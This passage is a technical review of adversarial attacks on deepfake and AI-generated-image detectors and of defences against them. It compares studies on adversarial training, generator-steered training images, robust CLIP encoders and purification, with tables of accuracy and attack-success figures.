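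If this account is correct, adversarial training at 8/255 should fail, or greatly reduce clean accuracy, when a detector relies on sensor grain, noise residuals or the faint texture from upsampling. The collapse of FreqNet and NPR, which rely on fine detail, is consistent with this prediction, but CNNSpot's collapse at 1/255 is hard to reconcile with it because ProGAN also leaves coarser traces.

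Developers also can't predict robustness from a trace's strength in the pixels alone. UnivFD withstands compression but not attacks, because a deep network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in its features. Developers would have to measure the ratio in the features that their own detector uses.

In face swaps, the differences across a blending boundary can exceed a few brightness steps, so a detector that relies on them should lose less clean accuracy under adversarial training.

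## Adversarial training of face-swap detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) adversarially trained five detectors of manipulated faces, and their clean accuracy barely changed. This fits the prediction about blending boundaries. However, the training method also differed from those that made detectors of fully generated images collapse, and the face detectors lost most of their robustness on a second collection of videos.

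### Five detectors, three attacks and eleven training strategies

The five detectors rely on different traces. Xception is a general image-recognition network that often serves as a baseline. RECCE learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them, and UCF separates the traces that many forgery methods share from those specific to one. SPSL uses frequency distortions caused by upsampling and blending, and SRM uses noise residuals.

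Serrano and colleagues trained all five on FaceForensics++, whose fakes come from four methods of altering faces. They used a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2, only for testing. It shows different people, and its fakes come from a face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ does not include.

The eleven training strategies each used one, two or all three of the attacks FGSM, PGD and FPBA, all with a perturbation budget of 9/255. FGSM changes the image in a single step, and PGD is a stronger version that takes several. FPBA, which Diao and colleagues introduced, also targets the frequency spectrum. Some strategies generated perturbations using only an ordinary version of the detector being trained, while others used all five detectors. Every training set contained 80% clean images and 20% adversarial ones.

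The tests follow a scheme from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023). An attacker without access to a detector can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and use it to create perturbations that may also fool the detector. The scheme sorts these attacks into eight cases, according to whether the surrogate and the detector match in dataset source, model architecture and class balance (hence DUMB). Serrano and colleagues kept the balance equal, which leaves four cases.

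Serrano and colleagues also changed the meaning of dataset mismatch. For Alecci and colleagues, it means that the surrogate and the target are trained on different data. In the face-swap experiment, both were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images came from elsewhere. The results on Celeb-DF-V2 therefore show how detectors handle attacks on unfamiliar videos. Serrano and colleagues also draw conclusions about how well an attacker would do without the defender's training data, which these results can't show.

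### Clean performance

The table gives AUROC on clean images, averaged over the five detectors:

| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.798 |
| PGD | 0.955 | 0.817 |
| FGSM | 0.949 | 0.825 |
| FPBA | 0.949 | 0.819 |
| All three | 0.951 | 0.821 |
| All three, from all five detectors | 0.943 | 0.829 |

The largest loss on FaceForensics++ was 0.011, and every strategy in the table improved detection on Celeb-DF-V2. The perturbed images may have acted as augmentation, which also helped some detectors with unfamiliar generators. There is no measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

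A small change in AUROC can matter at a strict threshold. If the scores of real and fake images follow normal distributions of equal width, then at a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.954 misses about 48% of fakes, and one with 0.943 misses about 54%.

AUROC also doesn't show whether hardening shifted the scores relative to the threshold, as it did when Sun and colleagues' detectors gave nearly all unfamiliar faces the same label. Serrano and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, so a milder shift of this kind could have gone unnoticed.

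### Robustness to familiar and unfamiliar attacks

They measured robustness by attack success, which they define as the share of attacked images that a detector misclassifies. Averaging their figures for the individual detectors on FaceForensics++ shows how much depended on the attack:

| Attacks used in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
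| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Each strategy almost eliminated the success of the attacks used in training but left the detectors fairly vulnerable to the others. All three attacks are limited to changes of up to 9/255, so a detector that could withstand every such change would resist all of them. The PGD-trained detectors clearly could not, because FGSM, a weaker attack, still succeeded on 31% of images.

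PGD's success rate of 0.1% is suspiciously low. Under the same assumption about scores, an AUROC of 0.955 implies that a detector misclassifies about 12% of clean images even at the best threshold. If attack success counts every misclassified image, the hardened detectors were far more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. They may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, as Sun and colleagues' version of DIRE apparently did.

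### Robustness on unfamiliar videos

The next table gives attack success averaged over the three attacks. "Same" means the perturbations came from the original version of the detector under test, and "other" means they came from the other four detectors.

| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF-V2, same | Celeb-DF-V2, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
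| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, from all five detectors | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, from all five | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, from all five | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, from all five | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

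On FaceForensics++, training on more varied examples generally made detectors more robust. Training on all three attacks from all five detectors lowered the success rate of other detectors' perturbations from 68.7% to 6.2%. On Celeb-DF-V2, the same strategy was slightly worse than no hardening. When the perturbations came from the same model, six of the eight hardened versions in the table did worse than the ordinary detectors, and the two trained on FPBA did better.

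Results for attacks left out of training followed the same pattern. Training detectors on PGD and FGSM reduced FPBA's success rate on FaceForensics++ from 85.8% to 35.7% but raised it on Celeb-DF-V2 from 45.5% to 64.1%. On Celeb-DF-V2, training on either of the other two pairs of attacks also made detectors more vulnerable to the attack left out. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfitted to the particular perturbations in their training data.

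That explanation is incomplete, because the perturbations on Celeb-DF-V2 came from the same models and attacks. A detector that had only memorised what the perturbations look like should have recognised them there too. What the detector learned must depend partly on properties of the underlying video, such as the camera, the compression or the faces.

The size of the failure is also uncertain. With an AUROC of about 0.8, a detector misclassifies roughly 28% of clean images even at the best threshold, so some of the "successful" attacks may be ordinary errors. When PGD attacked the same model used to generate its adversarial images, it succeeded on 99.6% of FaceForensics++ images but only 65.1% of Celeb-DF-V2 images. Such an attack involves no transfer, although Serrano and colleagues describe the difference as weaker transfer. Whatever caused it makes small departures from the 53% baseline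 unreliable. The contrast between the datasets is much larger than those departures, as hardening reduced attack success by 54 to 85 points on FaceForensics++ and by at most 5.5 on Celeb-DF-V2.

(They also report a mitigation rate, meant to be the relative reduction in attack success. For PGD training on Celeb-DF-V2 it is positive, at 10.3%, even though attack success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. The success rates are therefore a better guide.)

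Adversarial training can make ordinary image classifiers more vulnerable too. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the DUMB scheme to adversarially trained models, using the same 80/20 mix. The classifiers separated cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. In about 130,000 evaluations with 13 attacks, adversarial training made a classifier more vulnerable 20.5% of the time. Most of these cases were fairly harmless, because 73% involved attacks that had succeeded on no more than a fifth of images before adversarial training.

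Such failures were no more common when the attacker and defender trained on different data. Half of the comparisons had this mismatch, and they produced 48% of the failures. But the two datasets for each task came from Google and Bing image searches, so they probably resemble each other more than two deepfake collections do. And on the hardest task, telling men from women, adversarial training helped much less when the datasets differed.

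### Attacks made on the original detectors

Serrano and colleagues generated all their test perturbations using the original detectors, then tested the retrained detectors on them. The 1.1% success rate is therefore for an attacker who has a copy of the detector from before hardening. An attacker with access to the hardened detector would look for its new weaknesses, so the detector is probably less robust than this rate suggests. The experiments of Marchiori and colleagues have the same limitation.

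In earlier work on object recognition, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trained networks partly on perturbations made with fixed, pre-trained models. The networks became much more robust to attacks transferred from models they had not seen, but not to iterative white-box attacks.

Serrano and colleagues also stopped the PGD attack after only four steps because that was enough to reach the full perturbation budget, but a perturbation of the maximum size is not necessarily the most damaging one of that size. Networks trained on mixed data may be especially likely to look robust in a short test. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, the accuracy of networks trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images kept falling as the attack took more steps, reaching 20.9% after 2,000. The accuracy of networks trained only on adversarial images levelled off at 39.2%.

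Averages over surrogate models can understate how vulnerable a detector is. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors without hardening and attacked each with perturbations made on the others, with a budget of 8/255. With one attack, a single surrogate's perturbations fooled the target on an average of 7% of the fakes it had previously caught, and with another attack the average was 20%. The rate was 64% when they counted a fake as successful if any surrogate's perturbation worked, even after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all of its fake images. The 64% is an upper limit, since a real attacker would need some way to find out which perturbation works.

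The same experiment suggests that Serrano and colleagues' setting favoured attackers in another way, because all their surrogates shared the target's training data. In the experiment, sharing training data raised attack success by 3 points for one attack and 19 for the other. An outsider with a single surrogate might therefore do worse than Serrano and colleagues' figures indicate, but one with many surrogates and a way to check the results might do better.

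### Why clean accuracy did not fall

The simplest explanation is that 80% of the training images were clean. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, one can work out how large the adversarial share has to be before it changes what a classifier learns. Let this share be $q$. As before, the strong feature is correct with probability $p$, and the weak features together are almost always right on clean images and wrong on attacked ones. When the two kinds of feature disagree, the strong one is right in a share $qp$ of all training images, and the weak ones are right in a share $(1-q)(1-p)$. Training then favours the strong feature only if

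$$qp > (1-q)(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 1-p.$$

If 20% of the training images are adversarial, the classifier gains robustness only if the strong feature is right more than 80% of the time. If the feature is right only 62% of the time, which is about how often people correctly judge whether a picture is generated, the classifier does best by ignoring the adversarial images. It then keeps its clean accuracy and gains no robustness. If the feature is right 90% of the time, the classifier becomes robust, but its clean accuracy falls to 90%.

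In real classifiers, this trade-off is more gradual. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues got 92.2% clean accuracy from ordinary training, 79.6% from training only on adversarial images, and 84.7% from an even mix of clean and adversarial images. The mix recovered about five of the thirteen points of clean accuracy lost to purely adversarial training, but it lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. Mixing does not always prevent a collapse either. Sun and colleagues' ResNet collapsed even though it was trained on a mix.

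Mixing alone therefore explains high clean accuracy better than it explains the combination of that accuracy with 1.1% attack success. A detector can achieve both if it can tell perturbed images from clean ones and apply a different rule to each. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* showed that one network can hold two such rules. Its networks had one set of normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals, for clean images and another for adversarial images. With the clean set, a network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly more than after ordinary training. With the adversarial set, it reached 38.3% robust accuracy, close to the best result from training on adversarial images alone. The researchers chose which set to use. A face-swap detector trained on fixed attacks could select the rule itself if those attacks leave a recognisable pattern, but a new attack might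 not leave the same one.

Marchiori and colleagues did not study face swaps, but their results also suggest that the training recipe affects clean accuracy. Eight of their nine strategies changed clean performance by less than 0.15%, even though the FGSM and PGD perturbations used in training were over five times as large as 9/255. One of the eight generated new adversarial examples throughout training, so keeping clean accuracy does not require a fixed set. The ninth strategy, which combined FGSM and PGD, lowered clean accuracy by 4.3%. Serrano and colleagues saw no such drop when they combined attacks.

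The remaining explanation is that face-swap traces are strong enough to survive a perturbation of 9/255. If that were the whole answer, other kinds of adversarial training should also cost little on FaceForensics++. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, found a substantial cost. They hardened RealForensics, a detector that analyses short video clips, with a budget of 8/255. For FaceForensics++, they trained it on three forgery methods at a time and tested it on the fourth. For a second collection, DeeperForensics, they trained it on all four. The figures are AUROC on clean videos, then under a white-box PGD attack:

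| Training | FaceForensics++ | DeeperForensics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.915 / 0.011 | 0.936 / 0.010 |
| Standard adversarial | 0.784 / 0.735 | 0.845 / 0.782 |
| TRADES | 0.840 / 0.767 | 0.881 / 0.780 |
| AFSL | 0.898 / 0.807 | 0.929 / 0.836 |

Standard adversarial training lowered clean AUROC on FaceForensics++ by 0.131. AFSL, Khan and colleagues' own method, lowered it by 0.017 and was also the most robust. It trains the detector to classify clean videos, and adds a penalty when a video's features change under attack and a smaller penalty when real and fake videos have similar features. The loss of clean AUROC on face swaps therefore depends heavily on the training method, so strong traces cannot be the complete explanation. They may still contribute, because even standard adversarial training produced a working detector, which most attempts on fully generated images did not.

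The detector also remained robust on DeeperForensics, which was not in its training data. But DeeperForensics applies a new face-swapping method to the real videos of FaceForensics++, whereas Celeb-DF-V2 has its own videos. This suggests that unfamiliar source videos may reduce robustness more than unfamiliar forgery methods do, although the two experiments also used different detectors and training methods.

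Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training the same five detectors with different shares of adversarial images, some fixed in advance and some regenerated during training, and then attacking each detector directly. If the 80/20 versions lost most of their robustness under direct attack, their high clean accuracy would show only that they had learned to handle the original perturbations.

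## Adversarial examples that raise accuracy on unseen generators

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when the test images come from generators or forgery methods absent from the training data. For example, it made Serrano and colleagues' face-swap detectors slightly more accurate on Celeb-DF-V2. Other researchers have used adversarial examples specifically to help detectors generalise, rather than to protect them from attack. The largest gains come from adversarial examples that a generator produces directly, without perturbing the pixels of a finished image.

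### Adversarial blur in face-swap detection

*Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* (Wang, Guo and Zuo, 2021) was an early attempt to remove the fine detail that makes familiar forgeries too easy to recognise. It trained a detector together with two small networks, one that blurs real images and one that blurs fakes. Each network blurs different parts of an image by different amounts, and training adjusts the amounts to increase the detector's loss, whereas ordinary augmentation blurs whole images at random.

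The detector, EfficientNet, learned from a single forgery method in FaceForensics++. The table gives its AUROC on that method and its average on five unfamiliar sources, namely the other three methods in FaceForensics++ and two separate collections:

| Training | Familiar method | Five unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.988 | 0.641 |
| Random noise, blur and JPEG | 0.989 | 0.644 |
| Pixel perturbations (FGSM) | 0.980 | 0.679 |
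| Adversarial blur | 0.987 | 0.709 |
| Adversarial blur and pixel perturbations | 0.984 | 0.723 |

Every adversarial method lost a little on the familiar forgery and gained more on the others. The gains were uneven, and on FaceSwap, one of the unfamiliar forgeries, the best detector reached only 0.50, which is chance. Adversarial blur also had little advantage over random JPEG compression when only the compression was unfamiliar. On lightly compressed video, detectors trained on uncompressed video scored 0.664 with ordinary training, 0.951 with random JPEG compression and 0.959 with adversarial blur.

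### Changing the generator's starting noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, suspected that detectors learn patterns tied to this noise and neglect traces that many generators share. To test this, they used the same prompt and generator (Stable Diffusion 1.4) and adjusted only the starting noise until a detector labelled the picture real. The adjusted pictures are still ordinary outputs of the generator, and on average they matched their prompts as well as the originals did.

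They collected six such pictures for each of 1,000 prompts, one prompt per ImageNet category. They then retrained detectors on their original training data (photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage) plus the 6,000 difficult pictures, labelled as fake.

The next table shows accuracy on GenImage's eight generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong count as familiar because the original ResNet-50 classified their images with over 97% accuracy, although of the three, only Stable Diffusion 1.4 was in the training data. The other five are Midjourney, ADM, GLIDE, VQDM and BigGAN. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while CLIP's own weights stay fixed.

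| Detector | Three familiar generators | Five unfamiliar generators | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 98.6% | 53.1% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 83.6% | 68.5% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, original | 94.9% | 69.8% | 79.2% |
| CLIP, final layer retrained | 94.7% | 77.7% | 84.1% |
| CLIP, all weights retrained | 87.1% | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| CLIP, adapter and final layer trained | 97.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% |

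The CLIP detector with an adapter improved on both groups, and its overall accuracy rose by 15 points. Some of this could come from the adapter, which the original detector lacked. To compare types of adversarial example, Zhou and colleagues also trained the version with an adapter on pixel perturbations of three sizes, about 8/255, 13/255 and 26/255:

| Attack used in training | 8/255 | 13/255 | 26/255 |
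|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.1% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 81.8% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

All nine versions beat the original accuracy of 79.2%, but the best was 11 percentage points behind the version trained on difficult generator outputs. The adapter therefore can't explain most of that version's gain unless the pixel perturbations cancelled the adapter's benefit in the other nine. Training another version on 6,000 extra ordinary images would have shown whether the adapter was responsible.

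None of the nine collapsed, although adversarial training at 8/255 had reduced UnivFD, another CLIP-based detector, to chance accuracy on GenImage. A likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues used a milder training method, making the perturbations against the original detector instead of updating them during training. The face-swap experiments that reduced clean accuracy only slightly used a similar method.

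The CLIP detector with an adapter performed very differently on two further test sets. On GenImage++, which Zhou and colleagues built with newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 along with some older ones, its accuracy was 96.8%, against 73.5% for the next best detector. The set contains no photographs, so this is only the share of fakes caught. On Chameleon, a collection of real and generated images from the internet, the same detector caught 33.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 9.8% of real images. Its overall accuracy of 66.1% was the highest among detectors trained on the same data, but labelling every image real would give about 57%.

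File formats may explain part of this contrast. Zhou and colleagues saved their difficult images as PNGs, the same format as GenImage's fakes, so retraining on them did nothing to stop a detector from associating compression with real images.

### Mistakes inside and outside the generator's range

The case for such training examples depends on where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold, the tiny part of the space of possible pixel values that natural images occupy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. When they perturbed images of letters, the nearest unperturbed letter was almost always the original.

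They also made adversarial examples that stayed inside the region, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. A classifier could encounter such an image in normal use and would misclassify it, so training on it corrects an ordinary error, much as more data would. Training on an image outside the region mainly teaches the classifier about inputs that only an attacker would supply.

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction to explain why adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers but not that of some language models. In one CIFAR-10 result, the drop was 8 points. Adversarial examples fell further outside the region in the early layers of three image networks than in those of two BERT-type language models. This is a correlation across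 only five models, and other differences between images and text could also explain it.

Forensics suits this approach in one respect, because everything a generator produces is fake and so the label is always correct. Stutz and colleagues had to make sure that their changes did not turn an image of a 5 into one of a 6.

The same fact weakens their objection to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. They call its argument questionable because the attacker in the artificial task may change an example's true label by shifting the weak features, which makes the example more typical of the other class. A forensic label records where a picture came from, so a perturbation cannot change it.

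### PROBE and steered generators

In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) alter the generator instead of its starting noise. Their method, PROBE, uses the detector's output to train a small adapter inside the generator, so that it produces images the detector labels real. It penalizes images that differ too much from what the original generator would have made. The detector then trains on its original data plus 20,000 of these images and 20,000 photographs with matching captions.

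Average balanced accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 87.4% to 93.9% for a detector based on the foundation model DINOv2. Accuracy on familiar generators fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.4% for the ResNet on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 99.6% to 98.3% for the DINOv2 detector on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A better threshold can't account for the whole gain, because the ResNet's average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also rose from 73.5% to 84.7%. Cao and colleagues also compressed GenImage's fakes as JPEGs, which reduces the influence of file format.

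The ResNet did not improve on some unseen generators. Its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.4% on BigGAN and from 49.0% to 46.9% on images from Adobe's Firefly. Cao and colleagues point out that BigGAN's frequency spectrum has a grid-like pattern that the steered images lack, so training on those images did little to help the ResNet detect BigGAN's.

They also compared PROBE with other sources of extra training images for the ResNet, this time on five of the benchmarks:

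| Extra training images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 67.5% |
| The same, with pixel perturbations | 70.6% |
| Images perturbed during generation | 70.2% |
| PROBE | 76.0% |

About a third of PROBE's gain came from having more generated images. Pixel perturbations did as well as perturbations inside the generator, which is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found. The two experiments used different networks and slightly different attacks, so both results may be right, but staying within the generator's range evidently does not guarantee a larger gain.

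Realism also mattered less than one might expect. Without the penalty for drifting, a score for image quality and fit to the prompt fell from 4.37 to 0.01, but the ResNet reached 74.7% on the seven benchmarks. The images probably kept traces of the generator that made them even after they stopped looking like photographs.

All these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Cao and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on "all datasets", which seems to include the test sets.

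### Two kinds of clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is an average over whatever generators the test includes. If a share $u$ of the test concerns unfamiliar generators, then

$$A_{\text{clean}} = (1-u)\,A_{\text{familiar}} + u\,A_{\text{new}}.$$

A detector may recognise one generator by a mark that no other generator leaves. If training makes it rely instead on a weaker trace that many generators share, $A_{\text{familiar}}$ falls and $A_{\text{new}}$ rises. The effect on overall accuracy then depends on $u$. The ResNet that Zhou and colleagues retrained lost 15.0 points on the familiar generators and gained 15.3 on the others, so its overall accuracy improves only if $u$ is above about 50%. In GenImage $u$ is five eighths, and accuracy rose by four points. The same retraining would lower overall accuracy if most of the fakes came from Stable Diffusion.

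The ResNet may have lost accuracy because retraining made it more likely to label any image fake, rather than because it abandoned marks. The retraining added 6,000 fakes and no photographs, and gave each added fake up to three times the normal weight. A bias towards "fake" would cause false alarms and also catch more unfamiliar fakes. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate error rates for real and fake images in GenImage, so one can't tell whether this happened. Such a bias can't explain the gain of the CLIP detector with an adapter, because 97.5% accuracy on equal numbers of real and fake images means it mislabels at most 5% of the real ones.

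The distinction also helps explain why accuracy rose here but collapsed under standard adversarial training. The experiments that found collapses mostly tested detectors on the generators they were trained on, where there was no $A_{\text{new}}$ to gain. They also trained on pixel perturbations, which can hide faint traces. Changing the starting noise instead leaves the texture from upsampling and decoding in place, so the detector can still use it. Training on these examples should therefore reduce clean accuracy less, but for the same reason it gives little protection against pixel perturbations.

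### The attacks they tested

Zhou and colleagues repeated their own attack on the retrained CLIP detectors, using 100 prompts. It succeeded on 75% of prompts against the original detector, 57% against the one with a retrained final layer and 25% against the one with the adapter. The average number of steps rose from 44 to 161. In this test, unlike those of the face-swap detectors, the attack targeted the retrained detector itself. But a forger whose attempt fails can start again from different noise. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 68% of the time. Zhou and colleagues did not test pixel perturbations against any of the retrained detectors.

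Cao and colleagues tested only blur, JPEG compression and resizing, under which the DINOv2 detector stayed above 90%. They repeated the whole PROBE procedure twice with the ResNet, and accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.4% and then 80.1%. After the first round, the generator evidently still produced images that the detector misclassified and could learn from, but they don't report how often the retrained detector misclassified them. In the 2021 work on face swaps, Wang and colleagues used adversarial blur to attack ordinary ImageNet classifiers, never their own detectors.

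Results for another detector, DDA, suggest that good generalisation offers little protection against adversarial perturbations. DDA averaged 88.1% on the seven benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used, slightly more than the DINOv2 detector did before PROBE, but RAID's perturbed images had reduced DDA's AUROC to below chance.

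## Defences that leave the classifier's training alone

Because adversarial training can ruin a detector, several groups have tried to protect detectors without it. They have replaced the network that supplies a detector's features, checked each image for signs of attack, or added features that attacks are unlikely to change. These defences often preserve more accuracy on unattacked images than adversarial training. Their robustness is less certain, because few tests used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

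### Robust image encoders

Because UnivFD trains only a small classifier on CLIP's features, a developer can harden the CLIP network that produces them, called the encoder, and train the classifier as usual. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues published a way to harden CLIP using general images without labels. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, applied it to a detector of their own. For each image $x$, the training minimises

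$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is a perturbed copy of the image, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. The new encoder learns to give the perturbed copy the features that the original encoder gave the clean image.

Using the original encoder as the training target prevents one kind of collapse. Singhi and colleagues hardened a perceptual hash, a short code for recognising copies of an image. They first trained the hash to give clean and perturbed copies the same code, and it learned to give every image the same code. Training it to match the original model's codes prevented this.

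But this training is unrelated to forgery. If a fake differs from a photograph only in a texture fainter than $\epsilon$, the encoder may learn to ignore that texture along with the attacks.

In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested UnivFD with two robust encoders hardened by Schlarmann and colleagues at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The test set had 1,500 images from three collections, half of them real. The strongest attack had a budget of 8/255 and used other detectors to make the perturbations. The table also shows the share of fakes caught at a 5% false alarm rate, and the AUROC after the attacked images were shrunk and compressed as they would be on a social network.

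| Encoder | Clean AUROC | Clean fakes caught | Attacked AUROC | Attacked fakes caught | Attacked and compressed, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.914 | 65.9% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| Robust, 2/255 | 0.883 | 62.4% | 0.605 | 16.9% | 0.757 |
| Robust, 4/255 | 0.844 | 54.4% | 0.722 | 29.7% | 0.772 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat higher AUROCs under attack, 0.689 and 0.757, for the robust encoders.)

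The 2/255 encoder lowered clean AUROC by 0.031 and raised attacked AUROC by about 0.6. Moving to 4/255 lowered clean AUROC by another 0.039 but raised attacked AUROC by only another 0.117, the same pattern of diminishing returns that TRADES showed on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false alarm rate, the 4/255 version missed about a sixth of the clean fakes that standard UnivFD caught. Accuracy at the default threshold rose from 80.9% to 82.7% with the 2/255 encoder, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden part of the loss in clean performance.

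Zhang and colleagues got much worse results from the same two encoders. On ProGAN images, clean accuracy fell by 18 points, and accuracy was roughly 3% under PGD, about 2% under AutoAttack and 77% under C&W. Their reported average of 40.7% includes clean accuracy. The three attacks alone average 27.3% on ProGAN and 31.5% on GenImage. Even these averages overstate the defence's robustness, since an attacker can always choose AutoAttack. The two encoders also have identical clean and PGD accuracies on ProGAN, to two decimal places, so Zhang and colleagues may have tested the same encoder twice by mistake.

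The disagreement probably arises mainly because Zhang and colleagues attacked the hardened detector directly. Mavali and colleagues assumed an attacker without access to it and reused attacks from their earlier tests, most of which relied on other detectors.

In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) attacked four detectors based on CLIP and four based on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. White-box attacks tailored to each image succeeded every time. When they transferred perturbations from one family of detectors to the other, the success rate stayed below 46% at the weaker of two strengths. Perturbations made on convolutional detectors were concentrated in medium-to-high frequencies, and those made on CLIP detectors in medium-to-low ones. A new encoder can therefore resist transferred attacks partly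 because it differs from the networks that produced them, even if it is vulnerable to white-box attacks.

The drop in performance on clean images also varied with the test. It was 18 points of accuracy on ProGAN and 12 on GenImage, but only 0.03 to 0.07 of AUROC in Mavali and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but standard UnivFD also started from different levels of performance. It was nearly perfect on ProGAN, its training generator, and presumably used fine traces that the robust encoders suppress. It was already much weaker on Mavali and colleagues' images, which left less room for a drop.

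Singhi and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Hardening their encoder at 4/255 lowered mean clean accuracy on four commercial generators from 71.1% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 84.7% on DALL·E 3, where the detector had been best, but only from 55.9% to 54.0% on DALL·E 2. But their robustness figures are not credible, because the hardened detector scored 84.5% under attack, 20 points more than on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation can't exceed clean accuracy. The attack must have failed to find damaging perturbations.

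### Purification and feature squeezing

Another option is to keep the whole detector and clean each image before classifying it. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) states two requirements for such a purifier $\mathcal{P}$. If $c$ is the classifier, $x$ a clean image and $x_a$ its perturbed copy, then

$$c(\mathcal{P}(x_a)) = c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad c(\mathcal{P}(x)) = c(x).$$

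The second requirement is easy to meet in object recognition, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a diffusion model has added noise and removed it. It is harder to meet in forensics, because a purified photograph is partly generated. The damage to reconstruction-based detectors in *Fragile Reconstruction* showed this difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues found that purification damages other detectors too. They tested DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, and TPAP, which adds a counter-perturbation calculated with an adversarially trained network. They also tested feature squeezing, which compares a detector's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colours, and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack.

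The table gives accuracy on clean GenImage images, then accuracy under whichever of six attacks did the most damage:

| Detector | No defence | Feature squeezing | DiffPure | TPAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 95.5% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 2.1% | 66.9% / 59.5% | 52.3% / 49.8% |
| UnivFD | 91.8% / 0.0% | 90.8% / 0.0% | 60.7% / 55.8% | 51.9% / 47.2% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% / 0.0% | 95.2% / 0.3% | 50.6% / 50.6% | 51.8% / 49.9% |
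| NPR | 95.4% / 0.0% | 72.8% / 20.3% | 50.8% / 50.1% | 55.9% / 54.1% |

Attacks had almost no effect after DiffPure, because it removed most of the evidence they target. FreqNet and NPR, which depend on fine detail, fell to chance accuracy. TPAP did no better, perhaps because it needs an adversarially trained detector and those detectors had collapsed.

Feature squeezing preserved more clean accuracy, especially for UnivFD and FreqNet, but its protection depended on the attack. On ProGAN images, CNNSpot with feature squeezing classified 98% of images correctly under PGD but 0.4% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the defence failed against adaptive attacks.

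### How TRIM reverses labels

TRIM, Zhang and colleagues' own method, checks for signs of an attack and reverses the label if it detects any. Because there are only two possible labels, reversing a wrong one always corrects it.

It begins with the entropy of the detector's prediction, a measure of uncertainty. If the detector gives an image a probability $p$ of being fake, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

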